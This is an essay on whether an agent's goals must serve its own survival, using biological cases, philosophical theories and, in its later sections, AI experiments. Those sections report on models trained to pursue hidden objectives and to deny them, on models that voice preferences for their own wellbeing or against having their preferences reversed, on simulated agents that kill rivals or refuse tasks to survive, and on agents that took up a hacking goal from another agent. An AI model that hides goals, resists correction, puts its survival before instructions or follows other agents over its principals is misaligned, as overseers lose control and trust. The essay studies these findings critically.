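A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, typically takes over a cell, copies itself and bursts the cell to release the copies. Some infected bacteria die before the copies are ready, which biologists call abortive infection. *Bacterial defense mechanisms against bacteriophages* describes how this works in two species. In *E. coli*, a system called RexAB detects abnormal DNA that appears while the phage is copying itself, then halts cell division and kills the cell. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* has a toxin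 and an antitoxin that blocks it. When a phage gets in, the antitoxin breaks down and the toxin stops the cell from making proteins.

When a bacterium infected by a phage kills itself, its death helps neighbouring cells, which are often copies of it. *The ecological consequences and evolution of retron-mediated suicide* contrasts this with defences such as CRISPR-Cas, which cuts up the phage's DNA and so helps the cell that uses it. The death may also benefit a virus. Some bacteria carry a prophage, a dormant phage within their DNA. *The value of a prophage-borne defense system in phage–phage competition* describes prophage genes that cause abortive infection when a rival phage invades. If the neighbours carry the same prophage, the death protects copies of the prophage as well as copies of the cell.

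Fernández-García and Wood (2023), in *Phage-Defense Systems Are Unlikely to Cause Cell Suicide*, argue that these defences don't kill the cell for the sake of others but slow its metabolism, which makes phages multiply less. If they are right, the cell may be protecting itself. Even if they are wrong, the release of a toxin seems more like a fuse blowing than an action, because the cell isn't steering towards anything.

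Pacific salmon are a better counterexample. They leave the ocean, swim up the river where they hatched, leap waterfalls, compete for mates, spawn and die soon afterwards. This serves their offspring, and most people would call it action. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, explain that their death is programmed, not simply the result of exhaustion, and doesn't depend on how often they mate. Males of some small Australian marsupials die in a similar way. Testosterone sets off changes that let a male search for mates without eating or sleeping, and then destroy his immune system and muscles. All the males in a population die at about eleven and a half months.

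*Reproductive Suicide* reports that hormones control death after breeding in many species, and that removing the organs responsible can greatly extend an animal's life. In 1961 the physiologist O. H. Robertson reported that some kokanee salmon he had castrated before they matured lived to about eight, twice their usual age. Breeding once and then dying is uncommon, but Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found around 5,000 species in which animals have been reported to breed only once.

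Some hairworms grow inside crickets but have to reach water to breed. Infected crickets jump into ponds and streams, where the worm wriggles out and the cricket often drowns. Although the cricket moves its own legs, the jump serves the worm, and we would normally say that the worm makes the cricket jump. The survival requirement correctly implies that reaching the water is not the cricket's own goal. Any replacement for the requirement should imply this too.

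In 1981 Bobby Sands, an Irish republican prisoner in Northern Ireland, died after refusing food for 66 days. Nine others died in the same protest. Sands wanted the British government to treat him and his fellow prisoners as political prisoners, and he meant the strike to serve them and their cause. He plainly acted in refusing food, unlike a man in a coma who goes unfed. A martyr who accepts execution because she won't renounce her faith is also plainly acting.

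People who choose not to have children are sometimes grouped with people who endanger themselves, but their choice doesn't endanger them. They may want to pursue their own plans or care for other people. Their choice is a counterexample only if an agent's goals must serve reproduction, as they might have to under an evolutionary version of the requirement.

### The dilemma

If each of an agent's own goals must help that individual survive, swimming upriver isn't the salmon's own goal, and continuing the hunger strike wasn't Sands's. A defender could reply that under the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, something is an agent only relative to a particular coupling with its environment. The salmon could then be an agent while it feeds at sea and stop being one when it enters the river. But it steers and dodges predators with the same body in both places, so it would be odd for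 its agency to end there.

The alternative is to accept any norm the agent has adopted. Sands then meets the requirement, because he had committed himself to the strike. But so does anyone who has committed herself to reaching the bottom of the harbour, and it becomes hard to name a goal that the requirement excludes.

### Norms at several levels

Barandiaran and colleagues can avoid this choice because they allow acquired norms, including psychological and cultural ones, as long as these norms belong to some pattern that sustains itself. A norm can also begin in society and be taken in by an individual, who succeeds or fails by it and is changed by the result, as when someone breaks a promise and loses standing among her friends. A threat also need not be to the agent's life, since the agent may act to correct a tension or imbalance before anything worse happens.

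Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, say that metabolism makes such values possible but doesn't determine them. On this view, Sands failed by the norm his metabolism set but succeeded by one that came from his politics. This view doesn't settle which norm should take priority, but perhaps it doesn't need to, because people often have conflicting goals.

It is less clear that this reply works for bacteria. The higher level would have to be the population, and the 2009 definition requires the parts of an individual to depend on one another, so that each would tend to run down on its own. A worker honeybee soon dies when cut off from her colony, but a single *Lactococcus lactis*, one of the bacteria that turn milk into cheese, can start a new population in fresh milk. Its neighbours may benefit from its death without forming an individual with it. We also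 can't assume that they will benefit. Rodríguez-Román, Manuel and colleagues (2024), in *The contribution of abortive infection*, used simulations and experiments to investigate when such deaths can save a population of these bacteria from phages.

### Habits that keep themselves going

If a norm has to belong to a self-sustaining pattern, we need an example other than a living body. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) propose habits. They compare a habit to a path across grass. The more people walk on the path, the less grass grows there, and the more likely others are to use it. If people stop, the grass grows back.

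They turned this idea into a controller for a simulated robot. At any moment the robot is in a sensorimotor state, which consists of all its sensor readings and motor settings. With one sensor and one motor, you can draw the possible states as points on a sheet of paper, and the robot's behaviour traces a line across it. As the robot moves, the controller adds "nodes" along the line. Each node is a record of three things:

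N = ⟨p, v, w⟩

Here p is the state the robot was in, v is the speed and direction in which that state was changing, and w is a weight that helps determine how much influence the node has. When the robot returns to a state near p, the controller uses v to make the motors change much as they did before. The more often and more recently the robot has done something, the more likely it is to do it again.

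This robot has no separate reward function, but Egbert and Barandiaran report that under some conditions patterns formed that maintained themselves through its controller, body and surroundings together.

A habit of this kind has its own conditions for persisting. Suppose, for simplicity, that a habit loses one unit of strength each day and gains three whenever the robot performs it. If the robot performs it less than once every three days, the habit loses more strength than it gains and eventually disappears, although the robot would run just as well without it.

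Researchers have since applied the 2009 definition to this simulation. They argue that certain structures in the robot's sensorimotor activity count as individuals and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that help them persist. Their argument supports the claim that self-maintenance needn't be chemical, but the individuals it identifies are structures within the robot's activity, not the robot itself. Similarly, lighting another cigarette helps a smoker's habit survive, though she may wish she didn't want the cigarette.

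The way a robot's sensors respond to its movements also limits which patterns can become stable habits. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* compares simulated robots that have either a visual or an auditory sense. Habits that formed with the same sense resembled one another more than they resembled habits that formed with the other sense.

This allows a wide range of goals but excludes some that it shouldn't. A robot could acquire the habit of driving to the water's edge every morning, and that habit would be as good as any other. It couldn't acquire the habit of driving off the pier, because the first time would destroy it. Martyrdom can't become a habit either, because no one can repeat it.

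Defenders can reply that a whole way of life matters here, rather than a single act. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* quotes the view that preserving a person's "habitual identities" guides much of what she perceives, thinks and does. By refusing to renounce her faith, the martyr may be trying to preserve her life as a believer. But if that were her aim, she might do better to renounce it in public and pray in secret for another thirty years. She refuses because she thinks renouncing it would be wrong, even if refusing ends her life as a believer tomorrow.

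### What natural selection favoured

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a trait's purpose is whatever its earlier copies did that explains why organisms still have it. The trait needn't benefit the organism that has it now, or usually achieve its purpose. For example, a sperm's tail is for reaching an egg, though almost no sperm reaches one.

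This fits the salmon. Their ancestors left descendants by swimming upriver to spawn, so the journey is for breeding, even though it kills them. It also fits the cricket. The jump helped earlier worms breed, so it counts as the worm's trait, even though the cricket's body performs it.

Selection can explain the bacteria too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that it can favour helping a relative if

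rb > c

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r measures how closely they are related. Suppose an infected cell has a 2% chance of surviving if it does nothing, and its early death saves ten identical neighbours on average. Measured in lives, c is 0.02, b is 10 and r is 1, so the cell gives up very little for a large benefit. If the neighbours are unrelated, r is 0 and the benefit counts for nothing.

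Hunger strikes and childlessness are harder to explain because natural selection didn't favour them as such. Millikan answers that selection favoured general abilities, including the ability to form desires, and that the products of these abilities also have purposes. A desire's purpose is to bring about what is desired. So a wish to remain childless has a purpose, even though the ability to form wishes evolved because it helped our ancestors to have children. This account includes Sands, but it also includes anyone who wants to reach the bottom of the harbour, so it widens the range of goals again.

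The account also has trouble with an organism that has no ancestors. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and turning a dead tree into an exact replica of himself. Millikan accepts that nothing in such a replica would have a purpose at first. She says her theory is about what purposes are in the actual world, where organisms have histories, and not in every case we can imagine.

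That is a reasonable defence of a theory in biology, but it is less satisfying as a test of which goals are an agent's own. (Dretske's test, which relies on an individual's learning, has the same difficulty.) An exact copy of a salmon, assembled by lightning, would leap the same falls and avoid the same bears as the original. Millikan would say that its journey had no purpose. On the survival view, it could have the goal of feeding but not of swimming upriver, because only feeding would keep it alive. Neither account allows that the fish is trying to get upriver, though this would look obvious to anyone watching.

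### Whether a candle flame has goals

If maintaining itself is enough to give something goals, we face the opposite problem. A candle flame helps keep itself burning by melting wax and drawing in oxygen, but hardly anybody thinks it is trying to stay lit.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard answers that the flame has only one way of keeping itself going, so it has no alternative if the wax runs low. A bacterium, by contrast, can switch between swimming straight and tumbling as conditions change. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reports that Di Paolo likewise counts a system as a cognitive agent only if it can compensate when conditions become unfavourable.

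This condition doesn't quite exclude every flame. Candle makers often braid the wick so that its tip curls into the hottest part of the flame and burns off. When the wick gets too long, more of it burns, which keeps the flame steady and stops it from using up the wax too quickly. So the flame corrects one of the conditions it depends on.

A bacterium builds the receptors and flagella it steers with, but the flame didn't braid its wick. López-Díaz and Gershenson's remark about the wick matters most here. To have goals of its own, a system needs to regulate its behaviour as conditions change, and to produce and repair whatever does the regulating. If a flame made its own braided wick, it would be much harder to dismiss the idea that it had goals of its own.

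### Phones, queues and families

Tomczyk tests how far the 2009 conditions apply beyond single organisms. One of her cases is an extended cognitive system, an idea she takes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. A person and a device belong to one such system if they affect each other continuously while carrying out a task. For example, a blind woman might use a device that turns camera images into patterns of touch. Each movement of her head changes what she feels, and what she feels guides her next movement.

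Tomczyk argues that the woman and the device together meet all three conditions: they form an individual, they are the source of their own activity, and they pursue something they value. Tomczyk grants that the woman is responsible for meeting the conditions, but doesn't think this matters, because the activity is spread over the whole system.

This makes the conditions too easy to meet. If one living part can meet them for the whole, an operator and a delivery robot can also form an agent, and the harbour is that agent's own goal whenever the operator wants the robot to go there. The 2009 definition is stricter because it requires the parts to sustain one another. The blind woman keeps the device charged, but her body doesn't start to break down when its battery dies.

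Tomczyk also considers groups. John Mingers, who studies organizations, objects that a self-producing system has to make its own parts, but a group doesn't make its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications as the parts, with each one leading to more. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from the people involved.

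Tomczyk nevertheless concludes that some groups are agents. She draws on the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass, who uses the example of a queue. The people in it keep a rule of waiting their turn, and together they can make a newcomer follow it, which none of them could do alone. She admits it is hard to say what goal a queue exists to achieve.

The queue does seem to have a norm, but the norm isn't to go on existing. A queue that disappears because everyone has bought a ticket has done what it should. The same can be true of organizations with clear goals. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox ended when the disease died out, and it would have failed if it had prolonged itself by letting a few outbreaks continue. So even where a group has norms of its own, they needn't serve its survival.

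Barandiaran and colleagues did not count a kitten as an agent while its mother warmed it. Tomczyk also reports Fred Cummins's suggestion that if the mother and kittens are treated as one system, the warming comes from within that system and may count as the system's action. This proposal works better for the cats than for the woman and her device, because a newborn kitten does depend on its mother. But the mother can survive without her kittens, so the dependence is mostly one-way.

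### What remains of the requirement

Salmon and hunger strikers refute the claim that each of an agent's own goals must help it survive. A weaker requirement fits the cases better. The agent must maintain itself, including the mechanisms that guide its behaviour, and its goals must come from those mechanisms, but the goals can be fatal. A salmon's own brain and hormones send it upriver, and Sands's convictions were part of a life he had led for years. The cricket's jump into the water does not meet this requirement because it depends on the worm.

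Some cases remain awkward, such as the bacterium that an engineer has altered to swim towards poison. If the engineer changed its genes, the bacterium now builds the altered receptors itself, just as a salmon builds the glands that produce its hormones. The weaker requirement therefore seems to count reaching the poison as the bacterium's own goal. Requiring a history of natural selection would exclude this goal, but then the salmon assembled by lightning would have no goals of its own.

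The weaker requirement still excludes every goal of the thermostat and the delivery robot, because neither maintains itself. For systems that do maintain themselves, it excludes very few goals based on their content. An agent can't have a goal that its body and senses can't support, and a goal isn't the agent's own if something else, such as a parasitic worm, maintains it.

Survival limits an agent's goals as a whole more than it limits any single goal. A salmon can pursue a fatal goal after years of feeding, but a fish whose goals were all fatal from hatching would not live to pursue many of them. A woman could therefore have a fatal goal of her own, such as reaching the bottom of the harbour, as long as enough of her earlier goals had kept her alive.

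## What artificial systems show about given and acquired goals

People can clearly give a delivery robot a new address, but it is less clear whether they can give a chosen goal to a system that can plan, argue and write essays. Large language models are the first systems on which researchers can seriously try this. Companies train these models to continue human writing, and then to follow instructions.

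### Training a model towards a chosen goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wanted a model that secretly aimed for high scores from its reward model, the program that grades a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it also began exploiting the rest, which had appeared only in the documents. Four teams examined the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it.

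The untrained biases matter because a model can acquire a habit without acquiring a goal. A model that puts chocolate in every recipe may have learned only to mention chocolate. If it also does other things that have nothing in common except that a reward model would score them highly, it makes more sense to say that high scores are its goal.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) installed behaviours on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They trained half of the versions on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests that had uncovered the behaviour. They also trained every version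 not to confess to its behaviour. They tested each version in 50 scenarios, and all 56 displayed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

Some of these behaviours, such as inventing citations, are hardly goals. The training also taught the models to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the researchers told them in each test that they were PRISM-4. So the behaviour may be part of a role that the model plays when asked, and the model doesn't have to share that role's goals to play it.

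Researchers can also change many preferences at once. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated an assembly of citizens, recorded which outcome it preferred in each of many pairs, and trained a small model to make the same choices. The model already agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before training, and this rose to 90.6% afterwards.

Installing a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, for example about when to buy a car. Their scores for ordinary conversation were 85.7% of the original model's, but they scored only 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning still resembled the original's. Wang and colleagues then taught the same rules to fresh copies by showing them pairs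 of better and worse answers, and both scores were significantly higher. In another pair, both models showed the installed behaviour about 71% of the time, but one responded to ordinary questions by repeating itself.

The damage therefore depends on how somebody installs a behaviour, and not only on which behaviour it is. Wang and colleagues also suggest a way to limit it. A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it does, and you can mix the trained weights with the original ones:

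W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

The behaviour is at full strength when q = 1 and absent when q = 0. A designer can choose a value in between to weaken the behaviour and recover some of the lost abilities.

Heylighen thinks that language models learn human values along with human knowledge. These experiments show that the two can be separated, since a few thousand conversations were enough to make a model oppose regulation or favour a particular country. But many people flatter, oppose regulation and favour their own country, so these behaviours were already present in the human writing the models were trained on. None of the experiments installed a goal as strange as counting the grains of sand on a beach. The results therefore give much stronger support to the claim that a wide range of goals can be installed than to the claim that any goal can.

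### Goals in a prompt

The usual way to give a language model a goal is to type it into the prompt. The model may then pursue the goal only half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

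Here R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. A model that does its best scores 1, even if its best is poor. (Measures based on how well a goal predicts behaviour don't separate effort from ability in this way.)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks, which are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two blocks picked at random add up to 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures blocks accurately enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. It has achieved 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.75.

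The measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but the model may repeat them any number of times. If one block is 10 centimetres high and another is 9.5, a model that measures each once will get them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. If it measures each 16 times and averages the results, the chance of a mistake falls to about 7%.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Models took significantly more measurements of a block's height when estimating it was their only task than when the estimate was a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude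 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did less well than it could have. Newer models may do better.

The planning method in the corridor couldn't reduce its effort, because only the reward affected its choices. A language model's choices also depend on its earlier training. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may have trained these models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and either habit would interfere with measuring a block 16 times. They compare this to the way animals and people weigh a task against saving energy. It is therefore easy to give a model a goal in a prompt, but habits from training can conflict with that goal.

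An AI agent can also get its goal from another AI agent instead of a person. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, hundreds of AI agents in July 2026 took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, after another AI agent gave it to them.

### Preferences nobody chose

Training can also produce preferences that nobody asked for. Mazeika and colleagues looked for them by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then worked out how much each model valued each outcome. In their method, an outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

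P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of values predicts the answers well, the model doesn't have coherent preferences.

The values predicted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their most valued option more than 60% of the time.

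Some of the preferences would have been unwelcome to any company. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their final goals, though the models were only choosing between descriptions and weren't resisting anything.

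Later work has questioned how much these choices mean. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that models' answers to earlier questionnaires changed with prompt language and question order. It also notes that Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results. The preferences it inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

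Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model will work harder for something it says it prefers. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven models and found very coherent preferences, which predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer.

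The work for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better with different prompts. A direct appeal for effort produced work that won 76.8% of the time against work done without the appeal, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced work that won 61.2% of the time.

The models also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Their work then won only 40.5% of the time against work for a competition with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid. So an aversion that somebody had probably installed affected the quality of the work, while preferences that nobody had chosen did not. (Most of the preferred and less preferred outcomes involved saving lives, so a model may have had reason to try hard for either.)

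If a goal is something that a system's behaviour is directed at bringing about, these preferences are at best weak goals. They affect which of two options a model picks, but apparently not how hard it works to get the one it picked. A man who always says he would rather live in Rome, but never looks at flats there or learns Italian, has roughly this kind of preference.

If later models do acquire strong goals that nobody chose, that would mainly be evidence that designers don't fully control a model's goals. They could still have succeeded in giving it the goals they intended. Designers specify a small part of what a language model should want, and the training text fills in much of the rest.

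Goals that nobody asked for would count against the claim that any goal can be installed in an agent if they returned despite every attempt to remove them, or if they displaced the goals a designer tried to install. The existing evidence points the other way, since Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences with ordinary training. They also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, which resembles the convergence that Armstrong argued against, but they suspect that the models' overlapping training text caused this. If so, different text could produce different preferences. A much harder test would be to train a capable model towards preferences that hardly anyone has ever written down, and see whether they last.

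### Survival in a simulated world

Self-preservation matters more for strong definitions of agency than any other goal a system might pursue without being told to. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for it by having eight language models control agents in a simple world.

The agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving uses two units of energy, staying still uses one, and landing on a food source provides 50. An agent can also share energy, use 150 units to produce another agent, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contains no instruction to survive, but it includes the rule that agents will die if their energy drops below zero, and it lists killing other agents "to get their energy" as a possible action.

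When food was plentiful, agents reproduced without being told to. In a harsher experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Killing the other agent couldn't keep the attacker alive for long, since 20 more units would last at most 20 more steps of standing still.

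Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied in every trial. When the path led through poison, and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials. GPT-4o-mini also complied in a third, down from half on the safe path. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the poison every time.

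All these rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model in each condition, so the 83.3% could be five attacks in six trials. The results also don't fit a single drive to survive very well, because Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour for energy in half the trials but always walked into the poison when asked.

Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's rate of attack fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's earlier aggression may have reflected a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly disappeared when the situation became a game. This inference is strange, because people usually kill more readily in games than in life. The added sentence changed the story but not the rules, so it seems more likely to have changed which story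 the model was continuing. With only six trials in each condition, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time.

### Means, imitation or interest

An agent of this kind might protect itself for at least three reasons. Survival might be a means to some other goal, as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts. The agent might be imitating human writing, in which people facing death usually try to survive. Or it might have an interest of its own in continuing to exist.

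The means explanation fits the treasure task reasonably well. An agent that expects the poison to kill it before it reaches the treasure gains nothing by going in. The explanation is harder to apply to the two starving agents, because nobody had given them a task that required staying alive. You could say they had another goal left over from training, but then you have to say what it was.

Masumori and Ikegami favour the view that the behaviour comes from imitation. They think that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models absorb it by learning to predict text. The agents' messages support this. One agent announced its attack by saying "No hard feelings", a phrase it could have got from many films.

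An interest of the system's own is the hardest explanation to support from this experiment, because the simulated energy doesn't keep the model running. When an agent dies, a program removes it from the grid, but the language model stays on its company's servers unchanged. The same model may even be playing the other agent.

To separate the explanations, researchers could vary what survival is useful for, how the prompt describes it and what the system really depends on:

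| Change to the experiment | Survival is a means | The model imitates human writing | The system has its own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent will finish the task if this one dies | It takes more risks | It does what a character in such a story would do | It goes on protecting itself |
| The rules say "leaves the grid" instead of "dies" | Little change | It protects itself less | Little change |
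| A fault threatens the running system, and no human text describes such a fault | It responds if the fault endangers its task | It doesn't respond | It responds |

The most telling observation would be a system that protects what it really depends on when this doesn't help its other goals and nothing in its training text suggests it. None of these experiments has produced such a system. If a system failed to respond to a fault in something it depends on, that wouldn't prove much, because it may not have been able to detect the fault.

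A goal learned by imitation can still be the agent's own. If a model had learned from human writing to protect itself, and did so reliably in new situations, survival might count as the model's own goal under Dretske's test, because its learning would explain the behaviour. It would still be unclear whether surviving was good for the model.

### Machines with something at stake

Engineers can try to build an interest into an agent instead of waiting for one to appear. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a way to do this, which they called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. In their theory, an agent gets reward for moving an internal variable closer to a set point.

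Take a robot with a battery charge of h and a set point of h*. In the simplest version, its drive is the distance between them, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls in one step:

D = |h* − h|

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Let the set point be 80. If the charge rises from 40 to 70, the drive falls from 40 to 10 and the robot receives a reward of 30. If the charge is already 80 and rises to 100, the robot receives −20. Electricity is therefore rewarding only when the robot needs it, as food is to a hungry animal. The discounted total is

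Σ γᵗ rₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁

The robot cannot change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drives as small as possible.

Like Luck and d'Inverno's factory robot, such a robot will stop work to recharge. But the set point, h*, can be chosen as freely as the reward function in the corridor. If an engineer sets h* to 0, the same equations produce a robot that runs its battery flat and avoids chargers. The theory explains how an agent can regulate itself around a value, but not which value is good for the agent.

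In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observe that many researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and they ask "whose goals?" They answer that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. They want the stakes to come from the machine's body, so they propose robots made of soft materials full of sensors, which can detect damage and try to keep themselves in working order. They think such a machine might acquire something like feelings, and might then care about what it does.

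The proposal depends on the robot regulating its own condition, not just on its being easy to damage, since a wine glass is easy to damage and has no goals. But a robot could have delicate skin and an elaborate system for protecting it, and still rely on engineers to make all its parts and do all its repairs. Such a robot would fail the requirement that an agent produce and repair whatever guides its behaviour.

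Enactive approaches hold that a mind comes from a living body's interactions with its surroundings. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask separately whether an artificial system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself.

A program that learns from labelled examples neither evaluates its own results nor sets the standard for them, since people supply the right answers. A thermostat continuously measures how far the room is from its target temperature, but somebody else chose the target. A reinforcement learner can also evaluate an action by what happens much later, but its reward function still comes from outside. Some programs reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling what happens around them, and others set themselves new targets as they learn. Rafiee and Sutton think that these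 programs come closer to having their own goals, but that none has a standard that arises from its own organization.

Language models are grouped with the programs that learn from examples because they learn by imitating human writing. This is too simple for current models, since companies also train many of them by reinforcement learning. But the standard still comes from outside the model, so the point about whose standard it is still holds.

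By this test, a programmed survival variable, such as a robot's battery charge, is also an installed goal. The robot can evaluate its own charge, but an engineer made charge matter and chose the set point. A flat battery doesn't damage an ordinary delivery robot, so nothing about the robot itself makes 80% charge the right set point rather than 0%.

The answer changes if the robot needs power to keep rebuilding its own parts. With a set point of 0, it would stop rebuilding them and fall apart. The set point would be wrong by a standard that depends on how the robot keeps itself going, and editing the number wouldn't change that standard. The robot would be like a bacterium that swims towards a chemical it can't use. An engineer would have designed the robot's body, but parents and natural selection produced the bodies of animals, and defenders of the survival view don't deny that animals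 have their own goals for that reason.

This would still support only the weaker conclusion that the machine can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. As with the bacterium, it would leave open whether the machine has a welfare interest in staying together. Such an interest would be more plausible if Man and Damasio's machines felt anything, but a machine can keep a variable near its set point without feeling, as a thermostat presumably does.

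Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, but they mention the state of its battery, the condition of its hardware and the abilities it has learned. Maintaining learned abilities could apply even to software without a body. Programs that keep learning tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A program that practised its old skills to keep them would be maintaining something that its own activity had produced and that would otherwise decay. Such practice is closer to a habit than to a metabolism, and the program's owner could make it unnecessary by keeping a backup.
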